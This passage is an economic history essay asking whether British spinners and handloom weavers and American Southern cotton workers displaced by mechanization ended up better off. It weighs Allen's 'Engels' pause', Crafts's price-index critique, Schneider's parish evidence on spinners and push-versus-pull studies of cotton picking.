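# Did farm and craft workers displaced by mechanization end up better off? What historians have found

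## The question, and what national wage figures can answer

Mechanization is the use of machines for work previously done by hand or with animals. In Britain, it all but ended hand spinning and then handloom weaving between the 1760s and the middle of the nineteenth century. In the United States, it replaced most farm labour during the twentieth century. A displaced worker is someone whose work a machine took over, whether that person lost the job or stayed in it at falling pay. Historians do not dispute that the descendants of the spinners, weavers and farm hands became far richer than their forebears, but they disagree about whether the displaced workers themselves shared in the gain. Some think they did, while others think it went almost entirely to people who came after them.

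In the reassuring account, displaced workers on the whole moved into better jobs. Investors and journalists revived this account in 2026 to answer the fear that artificial intelligence will bring technological unemployment, in which machines take people's work and those people find no new work. Quartz (2026), in *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, noted that about 41 per cent of the American workforce farmed in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, and that the economy reorganized without collapsing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that if automation caused permanent unemployment, the tractor should have broken the labour market for good. Fortune (2026) reported a version from Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat, in which flash freezing cut farm labour from 30–40 per cent of the workforce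 to 2–5 per cent and the economy still came out ahead.

Counts of farm jobs don't show whether displaced workers ended up better off. Quartz put the number of self-employed and family farmworkers at 7.6 million in 1950 and 2.06 million in 2000, and wrote that the economy "absorbed these workers". Over fifty years, much of such a fall can come from farmers retiring while their children choose other work, so the figures could be the same even if no displaced farmer ever found a better job. The same article treats displaced agricultural workers "and their descendants" as one group. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) object to this. They call the belief that rising productivity benefits everyone the "productivity bandwagon", and they argue that the long view overlooks the people who lived through the change.

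For a displaced worker, "better off" can mean better than the worker's own past, better than similar workers whose work was not mechanized, or better for the worker's children and later cohorts (people born, or entering work, in the same years). Suppose a weaver earns 20 shillings a week before the power loom arrives and 21 shillings as a porter ten years later. Over the same period, a tailor of the same age, in a trade without machines, goes from 20 shillings to 26. The weaver earns more than he used to, but five shillings a week less than the tailor. If his daughter later earns 30 shillings, the family has gained too, but her wage does not make up for what her father missed.

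### Frey and the technology trap

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey made the pessimistic case in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Frey distinguished labour-replacing technology, which takes over workers' tasks and makes their skills worth less, from labour-enabling technology, which makes workers more productive or creates new tasks that employers need them to do. The textile machines of the early factories replaced labour, while much of the technology of the first three quarters of the twentieth century, in Frey's view, enabled it. Frey concluded that mechanization in Britain left three generations of working people worse off, while the gains went to industrialists.

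The trap of the title is political. Frey argued that for most of history, rulers feared unrest among craftsmen more than they wanted new machines, so they let guilds and crowds block inventions that threatened existing trades, and incomes stayed low. Britain escaped because its government sided with the manufacturers and sent troops against the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Frey saw a parallel with automation since the 1980s, which has reduced the number of middle-income jobs. Workers who lose by it today can vote, and they may vote to stop the technology, which would lead back into the trap.

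A reviewer in City Journal complained that Frey uses wages to classify technologies as replacing or enabling, then uses the classification to explain wages. Frey's evidence that recent technology has become more labour-replacing is that the real wages of men without college education fell, and the evidence that earlier technology was enabling is that wages rose. The complaint is strong for whole periods but much weaker for single machines, because no wage data are needed to see that a power loom does what a handloom weaver did.

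Frey has kept to the main claim since, though the numbers vary. On the Super Data Science Podcast's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025), Frey called the Luddites "essentially right" to riot, because they were not the ones to benefit, and said that two generations lost out. In a World Economic Forum interview (2026), Frey said it took "around seven decades" for the benefits of the factory system to reach the broader population. Seventy years is closer to three generations, so the smaller number looks like loose wording rather than a retraction. In *How Progress Ends*, Frey (2025) takes up a different subject, arguing that decentralized societies are good at exploring new technologies, that bureaucratic ones are good at scaling them up, and that growth stalls when institutions fail to adapt. Frey now puts more emphasis on new industries as the main source of both growth and jobs,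 and says that automation alone would have given the world cheap textiles and productive farms and little else. Frey also told the Super Data Science Podcast that governments should protect people rather than jobs, and gave the English poor laws as a precedent: Britain spent about 2 per cent of national income on poor relief, and places with more generous relief had less unrest.

Whether workers were "worse off" depends on the comparison. The national figures behind Frey's claim show that the average wage rose a little, so on average workers did not earn less than they had before. The claim holds only if it is about particular trades in which pay fell, or if it compares workers' pay with what they would have earned had they shared fully in the growth of output.

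### Engels' pause

The figures come from *Engels' pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen. Allen uses the phrase for the decades before about 1840 when British output per worker rose much faster than real wages (pay adjusted for prices). It refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in a book of 1845, near the end of that period. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, the real wage rose faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when Allen estimates that output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow at all.

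The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land, equals the average wage divided by output per worker. If both series used the same prices, these figures would put the labour share in 1840 at 1.12/1.46, or 77 per cent, of its 1780 level. A share of 60 per cent in 1780, for example, would have fallen to 46 per cent by 1840.

Allen himself estimated a smaller fall, from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts later explained most of the discrepancy in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He pointed out that the figure of 12 per cent for wage growth comes from an older index by Charles Feinstein, whereas Allen's calculations used a revised price index that gives 18 per cent, and that Allen's method should yield 39 per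 cent growth in output per worker, not 46. The ratio is then 1.18/1.39, or 85 per cent, which reduces a share of 60 per cent to 51. The figures of 12 and 46 per cent, which Frey repeated, therefore overstate the gap even on Allen's own data.

Allen did not put the pause down to greed or to bad luck. The explanation is a growth model, and it runs as follows.

1. After 1800 technical change speeds up. In the model it is "labour-augmenting": each worker now counts for more than one worker did before, much as if the workforce had suddenly grown.
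2. The stock of capital has not grown to match. Factories, machines, houses and city streets are all short, so an extra unit of capital earns more. Allen puts the gross rate of profit at about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century and above 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.
3. Employers cannot easily make do with more labour and less capital. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, and Allen's estimate for 1810 is about 0.2, so that a 10 per cent change in the price of labour relative to capital shifts the mix of the two by only about 2 per cent. With an elasticity below one, scarce capital takes a larger share of income, and wages stand still.
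4. Workers on average save nothing. Capitalists save about 20 per cent of profits and landlords about 14 per cent of rents, so a shift of income towards profits raises national saving.
5. The saving pays for new capital. By the middle of the century capital has caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rise along with productivity.

The fourth step can be checked with the model's formula for investment, which is (0.196 × the profit share + 0.138 × the rent share) × national income. If profits are 20 per cent of income and rents 22, roughly their shares around 1770, investment is 7 per cent of income. If profits are 40 per cent and rents 12, it is 9.5 per cent. In the historical data, investment rose from about 6 per cent of income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s.

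Allen fitted the model only to income shares in 1770 and 1860, but it reproduced the timing of the pause in between. When Allen ran it again without population growth, the pause disappeared, because there was no expanding workforce to house and equip. Without faster technical change, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. On this account, the pause required both population growth and faster technical change, and it ended through the same profits that had caused it.

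The model can't show how displaced workers fared, because it has only one kind of labour, paid one wage. No weaver in it loses work to a loom, and wages stagnate because capital is short across the whole economy. One can accept the whole model and still believe that displaced workers did much worse than average, or that they did no worse.

### What workers bought and what they made

Crafts's main objection is more fundamental than the correction of 46 to 39, and concerns the difference between consumption wages and product wages. A consumption wage adjusts pay by the prices of what workers buy, chiefly food, fuel, clothing and rent. A product wage adjusts the same pay by the prices of what workers make. Living standards depend on the consumption wage, while the division of income between workers and owners depends on the product wage.

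Suppose a worker makes one yard of cloth a day, which sells for 10 pence, and is paid 6 pence. A machine doubles output to two yards, and competition halves the price to 5 pence a yard. The day's cloth still sells for 10 pence and the worker still gets 6, so the labour share is still 60 per cent. The wage now buys twice as much cloth, but if the price of bread has not changed, it buys the same amount of bread as before. Anyone who compares the growth in output per worker with the growth in the wage measured in bread will wrongly conclude that the employer kept the difference.

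In Britain, cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper while food did not, and a given quantity of exports bought 44 per cent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. Crafts divided the money wages Allen had used by a new price index for all national output, which historians did not have in 2009. In the table, output and wages are set to 100 in 1770, and labour shares are percentages of national income.

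| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

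Between 1780 and 1840, on these figures, output per worker rose by 38 per cent, the consumption wage by 21 per cent and the product wage by 44 per cent. The labour share appears to fall by 13 per cent if it is calculated from the consumption wage, but to rise by 4 per cent if it is calculated from the product wage. Both calculations use the same money wages and output, so the difference comes entirely from the price index. The starting year also matters, though less. From 1770, the product wage grows slightly less than output per worker, and the labour share falls by 3 per cent. In the journal version, Crafts (2022) concludes that economists who want a historical case of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

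Allen anticipated part of this. He also calculated labour's share in current prices, which requires no price index, and found that it still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that result rests on older estimates of national income. Crafts notes that Allen's own later work with social tables, which are contemporaries' lists of the numbers and incomes of each class, gives a labour share of 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. On balance, the evidence now favours a roughly stable share. Profits did rise, from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but almost all of that gain came from landlords' share. A stable labour share also weakens Allen's model, because the low elasticity at its centre is derived from the shift in income shares that Crafts denies.

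Crafts agrees that consumption wages rose by only 11.6 per cent in the fifty years to 1820, and attributes this to slow productivity growth. As late as 1830, the whole country used only about 165,000 horsepower of steam. Crafts also thinks the outcome was good by earlier standards, because population was growing at 1.13 per cent a year, more than twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without wages falling. Based on past experience, that growth would have been expected to cut real wages by about 25 per cent.

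Others go on to argue that machines were not to blame. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames politicians, whose wars and grain tariffs made food expensive. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds war debt and bad harvests. Allen knew these explanations and set them aside because the model tracked wages without them. That is a weak reason to dismiss them, since a model can fit a wage series and still leave out something that affected wages. Yet expensive food could have held down the average wage while machines ruined particular trades, so these explanations do not show that machines left the workers they displaced unharmed.

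Historians also disagree about the wage series themselves. The economic historian Gregory Clark built a new index of consumer prices and found much faster wage growth than Feinstein had. Crafts reports that consumption earnings rose 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840 in Clark's series and 35 per cent in another by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, against 12 per cent in Feinstein's. On Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output per worker and did not pause. Allen replied that a price index combining the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is much closer to Feinstein's, and that even Clark's earlier wage series shows wages pausing for a time. He also argued that Clark had overstated national income in 1801 by using rents on new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising. Crafts, too, saw no good reason to prefer the newer wage data. Feinstein's series remains the usual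 choice, but the estimates differ widely, and much of the argument depends on them.

### What an average leaves out

Even if historians agreed on one wage series, it would be an average over every trade, and machines had reached few of them. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 per cent of British workers even in 1851, according to Crafts. If earnings halved in a trade with average pay and 5 per cent of the workforce, a rise of 2.6 per cent for everyone else would keep the national average unchanged. Crafts, who rejects the pause, writes that mechanization was "devastating" for some workers, such as the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed. The series also measure earnings, not hourly pay, so if people worked longer years, as some historians believe, part of even the small rise came from extra work.

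The other difficulty is that the people in the workforce change over time. A girl who began spinning at fifteen in 1780 would have been seventy-five in 1840, so a comparison of those two years includes almost nobody who was at work in both. The workforce also grew, from 4.5 million Britons in 1760 to 12 million in 1860 by The Economist's count, which it offers as evidence that technology created plenty of jobs. It did, but most of the people in them cannot have been incumbents, the workers already in a trade when its machine arrived. The same problem applies to the better jobs. On the figures that Crafts takes from the social tables, the number of lower-middle-class families, including those of shopkeepers and clerks, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. The tables don't name individuals, so we can't tell from them whether a shopkeeper was a former weaver, a weaver's son, or someone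 whose family had never woven.

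## Hand spinners and handloom weavers: the records of two trades

Britain had no labour force survey in this period, and most spinners and weavers worked at home for a piece rate, a payment for each unit of output, such as a length of cloth. For weavers, historians rely mainly on piece rates, estimates of the number of looms, and the evidence that weavers and manufacturers gave to parliamentary inquiries. Hand spinning left fewer records, and the best evidence comes from travellers' accounts and from surveys in which parishes described the work available to women.

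A fall in piece rates can overstate the fall in a weaver's earnings, because he may work longer hours and produce more cloth. If the pay for a length of cloth falls from 10 shillings to 4, and a weaver who used to finish two lengths a week now finishes three, the rate has fallen by 60 per cent but his weekly earnings have fallen by 40 per cent, from 20 shillings to 12. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that weavers also had a reason to exaggerate to the parliamentary inquiry of 1835, which followed their petitions for government help. But the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers.

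### The rise and fall of handloom weaving

Spinners twist raw fibre into yarn, and weavers make the yarn into cloth on a loom. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. It took about 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780, and about 300 with those of 1795. Yarn became plentiful, but weaving it into cloth still took a person at a handloom.

Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, traces how the extra yarn raised the demand for weavers and increased their earnings in the 1790s, the trade's "golden age". In his account, these high earnings made it profitable to develop power looms that were still fairly inefficient, because the looms saved expensive labour. Suppose a power loom does one weaver's work and costs 15 shillings a week to run. It saves 10 shillings a week if it replaces a weaver who earns 25, but nothing if the weaver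 earns 12. The power loom then devalued the weavers' skills and made them poor.

In 1910 the statistician George Henry Wood compiled the standard estimates of employment and earnings. The table combines them with the usual figures for power looms, both as reported by Acemoglu and Johnson.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
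| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | few | 20s 0d |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | – | 6s 3d |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – | – |

Estimates of handloom weavers' peak earnings vary. By one account, weavers in the golden age earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The 1835 inquiry put the figure at nearly 27 shillings for 1797 to 1804, and the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* gives up to 23 shillings for the start of the nineteenth century. Earnings undoubtedly fell afterwards. In 1806 handloom weavers earned twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820 they earned a fifth less. Acemoglu and Johnson find that the weavers' real wages more than halved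 between 1806 and 1820.

The weekly earnings of a weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 12 in 1833. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs fell only from 5s 3d to 4s 3d, so the money left for food, clothing and everything else fell from 46s 9d to 7s 9d. Consumer prices also fell after peaking around 1815, so the family's purchasing power dropped less than these sums suggest, but still substantially.

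The timing makes it hard to blame the power loom alone for the fall in handloom weavers' pay. About 85 per cent of the fall in weekly earnings between 1806 and 1830 had already happened by 1820, when factories employed only 11,000 weavers. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, began to fall at Bolton soon after 1800, when there were hardly any power looms. A better explanation for the early years is the growing number of weavers, which nearly doubled between 1788 and 1813 because the trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter.

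The historian David Landes estimated that power looms were hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the nineteenth century but did seven and a half times as much work by the mid-1820s. At that speed, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 would have done the work of about 106,000 handlooms, though many were probably slower. Power looms may well have been pushing down handloom weavers' pay by 1820, but they cannot have started its fall.

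The ease of entering the trade also weakens what Allen says about skill. If almost anyone could learn to weave, the high pay of the 1790s came largely from a temporary shortage of weavers, and newcomers would have pushed it down even without the power loom. The loom's larger effect was to keep pay from recovering.

### Why weavers stayed

Factory workers earned more than handloom weavers from about 1815, yet Wood's count of handloom weavers does not fall until 1832, partly because older weavers stayed in the trade. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on a government inquiry, reported in 1840 that young men were either earning better wages or abandoning the trade. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reprints his description of old weavers who depended on a loom "which they cannot leave till they leave the world and the trade together". He wrote that their sight was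 failing and their children had married and moved away.

Location made it harder for weavers of any age to leave the trade. In the mid-1820s, by the Open University's estimate, about 60,000 of the 150,000 people in east Lancashire were handloom weavers, so those looking for other work faced many local competitors. Between 1806 and 1820, cotton factories took on 36,000 more workers, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000. Other trades offered little. Coal miners earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800, and enclosure of common land had probably made it harder to go back to farming.

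Factories also preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. At home the whole family had worked together, with small children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, and wives taking turns at the loom. A man who went into the mill gave up that arrangement and control over his hours, often to compete with cheaper workers. Landes attributed the trade's slow decline to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who valued their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the explanation but give more weight to the lack of openings. Weavers left the trade rapidly in the 1830s, after factory work had expanded, which suggests that Acemoglu and Johnson are right.

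Low pay helped to keep handlooms in use. Weavers' high earnings had made the power loom worth developing, but after those earnings fell, employers could get hand-woven cloth so cheaply that they saved little by buying machines. In 1840 it was also still doubtful whether a machine could ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed with fashion.

Many of the weavers who seemed to be staying in the trade had only recently joined it. At least 132,000 of the 240,000 weavers of 1820 must have joined after 1788, some of them when pay was already falling. Weavers already in the trade during its golden age fared worst compared with their own past. A weaver who started at fifteen in 1788 had known the trade's best years, but he was forty-seven in 1820 and sixty-two in 1835, and pay never recovered during his working life.

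### How the trade ended

E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), set out to rescue the weavers and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He objected to judging people only by how history later turned out. If the weavers were casualties of history, he wrote, they were still casualties in their own lives, whatever happened afterwards. He also counted the loss of independence as a harm in itself, so a weaver could be worse off after moving to the mill even if his pay went up.

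Acemoglu and Johnson take up this argument and add an economic one. Like Frey, they expect workers to gain when technology creates new tasks for them. Workers can also gain when other industries expand enough to hire them, but the power loom created too few new tasks and too little growth in other industries. Workers could not bargain for a share of the gains, because the law kept them from organizing, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had quit another local employer.

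Duncan Bythell made the opposing case in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969). He accepted that pay had collapsed, calling the fall in money rates between the 1790s and the 1830s "spectacular", but he disagreed about the causes and about what the weavers could do in response. In a hostile review, *The Miners' Association & The Handloom Weavers* (1969), Patterson summarized Bythell as arguing that the weavers were not skilled, that machines were only one cause of their hardship, and that many could have taken other jobs, notably in factories. Patterson complained that Bythell used this argument to play down their suffering. The economist Clark Nardinelli also took a more optimistic view in 1986.

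As the Open University summarizes Thompson, the weavers died out, some of old age without successors and others early, from the effects of poverty. Bythell's account implies that many of them moved to other work. Wood's figures allow a rough test. If the weavers' ages in 1831 were spread evenly between fifteen and sixty, nobody entered the trade afterwards, and everyone stopped at sixty, ageing alone would have reduced their number by 42 per cent by 1850, to 139,000. Wood's figure for that year is 40,000. The other 99,000, seven in ten of those still under sixty, must have died or left the trade. Ordinary mortality would not kill seven in ten people of working age in nineteen years, so tens of thousands probably found something else to do.

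Early deaths may still have been common. During the depression of 1825 to 1827, perhaps half to three quarters of the handloom weavers in east Lancashire had too little work or none, and parish registers there record many deaths among children and young adults. But the Open University notes that historians have gathered surprisingly little data on weavers' deaths, so nobody can say how many died early.

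Weavers who left the trade did not necessarily find better jobs. Cotton factories added 144,000 workers between 1831 and 1850, while handloom weaving lost 200,000. Wages also do not reflect the high rents and poor sanitation of factory towns. John C. Brown (1990) used earnings from 1835 to estimate how much extra pay power-loom weavers needed to put up with these conditions. Allowing for them removes up to a quarter of the gain in factory workers' living standards by 1850. When Brown included handloom weavers, he found no improvement for cotton workers as a whole until the 1840s.

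Even that improvement may partly reflect a fall in the share of handloom weavers in the workforce, rather than higher pay. If factory workers had earned 120 pence a week and handloom weavers 75 pence in both 1831 and 1850, the industry average, using Wood's numbers of workers, would still have risen from 95 pence to 115, a gain of 22 per cent. The average rises when low-paid weavers are no longer counted in it, whether they have found better work or died.

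Weavers' children had a better chance than their parents of earning a factory wage. In a 1989 study of how Lancashire weaving families responded to falling pay, John Lyons showed that women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A weaver's wife or children were therefore more likely than he was to bring home factory wages. This income helped the family, but working in a factory at ten does not show that a child went on to have a better adult life.

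Handloom weaving lasted longer than most accounts say. Geoffrey Timmins, in *The Last Shift* (1993), dates the start of its decline to the trade upturn of the mid-1830s and follows the remaining weavers into the mid-Victorian period. He seeks to explain their survival by the type of fabric they wove and by family income. An old weaver whose children earned factory wages could keep weaving for pay that would not have supported him by itself. The old weavers Hickson described no longer had children at home to help.

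### The hand spinners

Acemoglu and Johnson think the spinners, who were displaced before the weavers, found new work more easily. The Hammonds thought so too, writing that workers stopped resisting spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because anyone the machines displaced found work in the growing weaving trade.

Cotton handloom weaving grew too little to employ most of Britain's hand spinners. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Benjamin Schneider's summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of Britain's population, spun by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, along with some children, and only farming is likely to have employed more people. Cotton handloom weaving added 132,000 workers between 1788 and 1820. Even if all of them had been former spinners, the trade would have absorbed fewer than one spinner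 in five.

Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found that hand spinners' pay was modest and did not rise during the eighteenth century, partly because the merchants who supplied the fibre could act as a cartel. High wages therefore cannot explain the invention of spinning machines in the way Allen thinks they explain the power loom. Spinning was valuable to women because they could fit it around other work, and at some times of year it was the only paid work available.

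Machines took over cotton spinning first, and wool and flax later. Early local reports are mixed. In 1791 people in Barnstaple, Devon, were uneasy about the new machines but had seen no real effect on trade. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, machines were driving out the less skilled spinners, while buyers wanted finer thread from the rest. Spinners were paid by the pound, and finer thread takes longer to spin, so those who kept their work had to do more for the same money.

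By the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed new kinds of work. This figure measures lost jobs, not unemployment, since some spinners certainly found work outside the textile factories.

Schneider used more than 200 written sources, chiefly three surveys, to find out whether enough other work appeared. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found that work for women was widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor in 1797, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, published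 replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 14 per cent reported none, and 19 per cent reported seasonal work, including some of the 34 per cent.

Because the parishes that replied in 1834 may have been poorer than the places Young visited, Schneider matched the places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, women spun in more than 40 per cent of the matched places, and work was scarce or irregular in only one. By 1834, none of these places reported any spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work.

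Matching rules out a difference between the two sets of places, but not other changes in the countryside over sixty years. Several parishes, however, blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The seasonal pattern also points to spinning, because women now lacked work in the months when farms did not need them, which was when they had done most of their spinning.

Schneider wrote partly in answer to economists and historians, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, who doubt that technology has ever caused mass, long-term unemployment. One of their arguments is that people had the same fear in the 1960s, when unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. Mokyr does not deny that workers suffered. In 2015 he and two co-authors wrote that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. They also wrote that the problem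 with the factories was the quality of the work, not the quantity. Schneider's findings are evidence against this last claim, at least for women.

He gives three reasons why others missed it. Women's work left fewer documents than men's, economic historians had not used descriptive sources systematically, and some scholars assumed that women gave up paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. The parish replies count against that last assumption, since they describe too little work for the women willing to do it.

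Schneider calls the case atypical, because few trades have employed so large a share of a country's workers and few machines have raised output per worker as fast as spinning machines did, by more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. He also cannot say how many women were unemployed, because each parish with little work for women counts once in the 34 per cent, however many women lived there and however many of them lacked work. In an earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), he wrote that the loss probably varied with who else in a household was earning and what other work the district offered.

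Many of the women in the 1834 replies had never been hand spinners. A woman of twenty-five in 1834 was born in 1809, long after factories had taken over cotton spinning. If she could not find work, she lacked a source of income that her grandmother had probably been able to count on. In parts of rural England, then, the harm lasted beyond the workers displaced by machines.

Like the national figures, the records of these two trades do not track individuals. Weavers disappear from Wood's count whether they became railway porters, emigrated or died in a workhouse. The 1834 survey describes the state of work in a parish but omits a spinner who had become a servant in the next town. To tell these cases apart, historians need sources that name the same person before and after the change.

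## Cotton workers in the American South: pushed out or drawn away?

Economists have used names in American census records to follow Black Southerners who moved north while machines were replacing farm labour. The migrants' later earnings are good evidence about displaced workers only if they left because of the machines. If a cotton worker left for better pay elsewhere (pull), he probably gained, because he could have stayed. If he left because farmers no longer wanted his labour (push), his new job may have been worse than the one he lost.

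### From sharecropping to the mechanical picker

Around 1930, plantation owners divided much of their land into plots and let them to tenants. A sharecropper, the poorest kind of tenant, usually worked 20 to 30 acres. He supplied the labour and half the fertilizer, the landlord supplied almost everything else, and each took half the crop. Four in five Black farmers were tenants, compared with about half of white farmers, according to Fligstein's *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* (1983).

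Cotton fell to 6 cents a pound in 1932, and the following year the federal government began paying farmers to plant less of it. Sharecroppers were entitled to part of the payment, but the money went to the landowner, who was supposed to divide it. A tenant who thought his landlord had cheated him could complain to a local committee of the county's farm agent and respected residents, usually other planters. In 1935 some officials in Washington tried to enforce a rule against removing tenants, and the head of their agency had those officials forced out. Between 1930 and 1950 the number of white tenants in the South fell by 416,000 and the number of Black tenants by 313,000, about half of each group.

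Tractors were available before the 1930s, but planters who ploughed with them still needed many workers for the autumn harvest, and keeping tenants all year was one way to have enough. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, argues that the Depression and the acreage payments removed this obstacle to mechanization. Pickers became easier to hire when needed, while the payments made land more valuable to its owner without guaranteeing the tenant a share. Landlords began to replace tenants and mules with wage workers and tractors.

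Fligstein tested a similar argument on 741 cotton counties. Counties that received larger payments cut their cotton acreage more, and those that cut acreage more lost more tenants. Tractors had a small effect on the number of Black tenants and no detectable effect on the number of white ones. This suggests that most tenants who lost their plots in the 1930s lost them because of cuts in cotton acreage rather than tractors. But Fligstein measured payments in total dollars per county, so his figures may partly reflect how much cotton a county already grew. He also did not test whether Northern wages drew tenants away.

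Landowners could also mechanize in response to workers leaving. Hornbeck and Naidu (2012), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared counties flooded by the Mississippi in 1927 with similar counties nearby that stayed dry. Black residents left the flooded counties at once and did not return, and landowners there then mechanized much more than those in the dry counties. The planters had tried hard to keep their workers, so they were not driving them off to make room for tractors.

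The Second World War turned the South's surplus of farm labour into a shortage, as men joined the forces and war industries hired. In April 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker. According to Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008), machines picked 10 per cent of American cotton by 1951 and 90 per cent about sixteen years later. They spread first in the West, then in the states around the Mississippi Delta, and last in the Southeast. Until the late 1950s cotton still needed thinning and weeding by hand, which gave planters a reason to keep some workers. Herbicides then replaced much of that work.

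### What the picking wage shows

Push and pull both reduce the number of pickers, but they move the wage in opposite directions. Suppose that at a wage of $3 a day, farmers want 100 pickers and 100 people are willing to pick. For each dollar the wage rises, farmers want 20 fewer pickers and 20 more people are willing to pick.

| Change | Pickers employed | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $3 |
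| Factories draw away 40 people who would have picked at any given wage | 80 | $4 |
| Machines reduce the number farmers want by 40 at any given wage | 80 | $2 |
| Both | 60 | $3 |

When factories draw workers away, farmers have to raise pay to keep the rest. Pay falls if machines replace pickers, because those who remain compete for fewer jobs. When both happen, a fall in wages means that demand for pickers shrank by more than supply, although some workers may still have left for better pay.

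Grove and Heinicke (2003) report in *Better Opportunities or Worse?* that the piece rate for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, after adjustment for consumer prices. The price of cotton fell by 16 per cent on the same basis, so the piece rate fell by about 18 per cent relative to the price of cotton. Growers who were short of pickers would have had to offer them a larger share of the crop's value.

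Pickers' daily earnings probably fell by less than the piece rate, because cotton yields per acre rose by 81 per cent and a picker can fill a sack faster in a fuller field. Planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas also brought in more than 300,000 temporary workers from Mexico between 1948 and 1964, according to *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'*, a paper on these guestworkers. Extra workers can lower wages even if demand for pickers stays the same, but they should also have increased the amount of cotton picked by hand. That amount fell by about 9 per cent a year, so demand must have fallen too. Still, if Mexican workers replaced Black pickers who had left for factories, wages would understate how much factory jobs drew pickers away.

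### How much was push and how much was pull?

The best-known estimate supporting the view that workers were drawn away is in Peterson and Kislev's *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986). They estimated the supply of pickers and the demand for them together, and attributed 79 per cent of the reduction in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting. In *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000), Holley used much the same method with different data on machine costs and a shorter period, and attributed 60 per cent to higher wages and 40 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting. Holley concluded that the Delta mechanized after its labourers had left for new opportunities.

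Grove and Heinicke object that both estimates attribute the whole effect to two causes, leaving out cotton prices and government programmes. They also criticize the data. Peterson and Kislev began their series in 1930, eighteen years before anyone could buy a mass-produced picker, and filled the gap by assuming a fixed ratio between the cost of harvesting cotton by machine and the cost of harvesting wheat. Both earlier studies used the national average manufacturing wage, which few farm workers could expect to earn.

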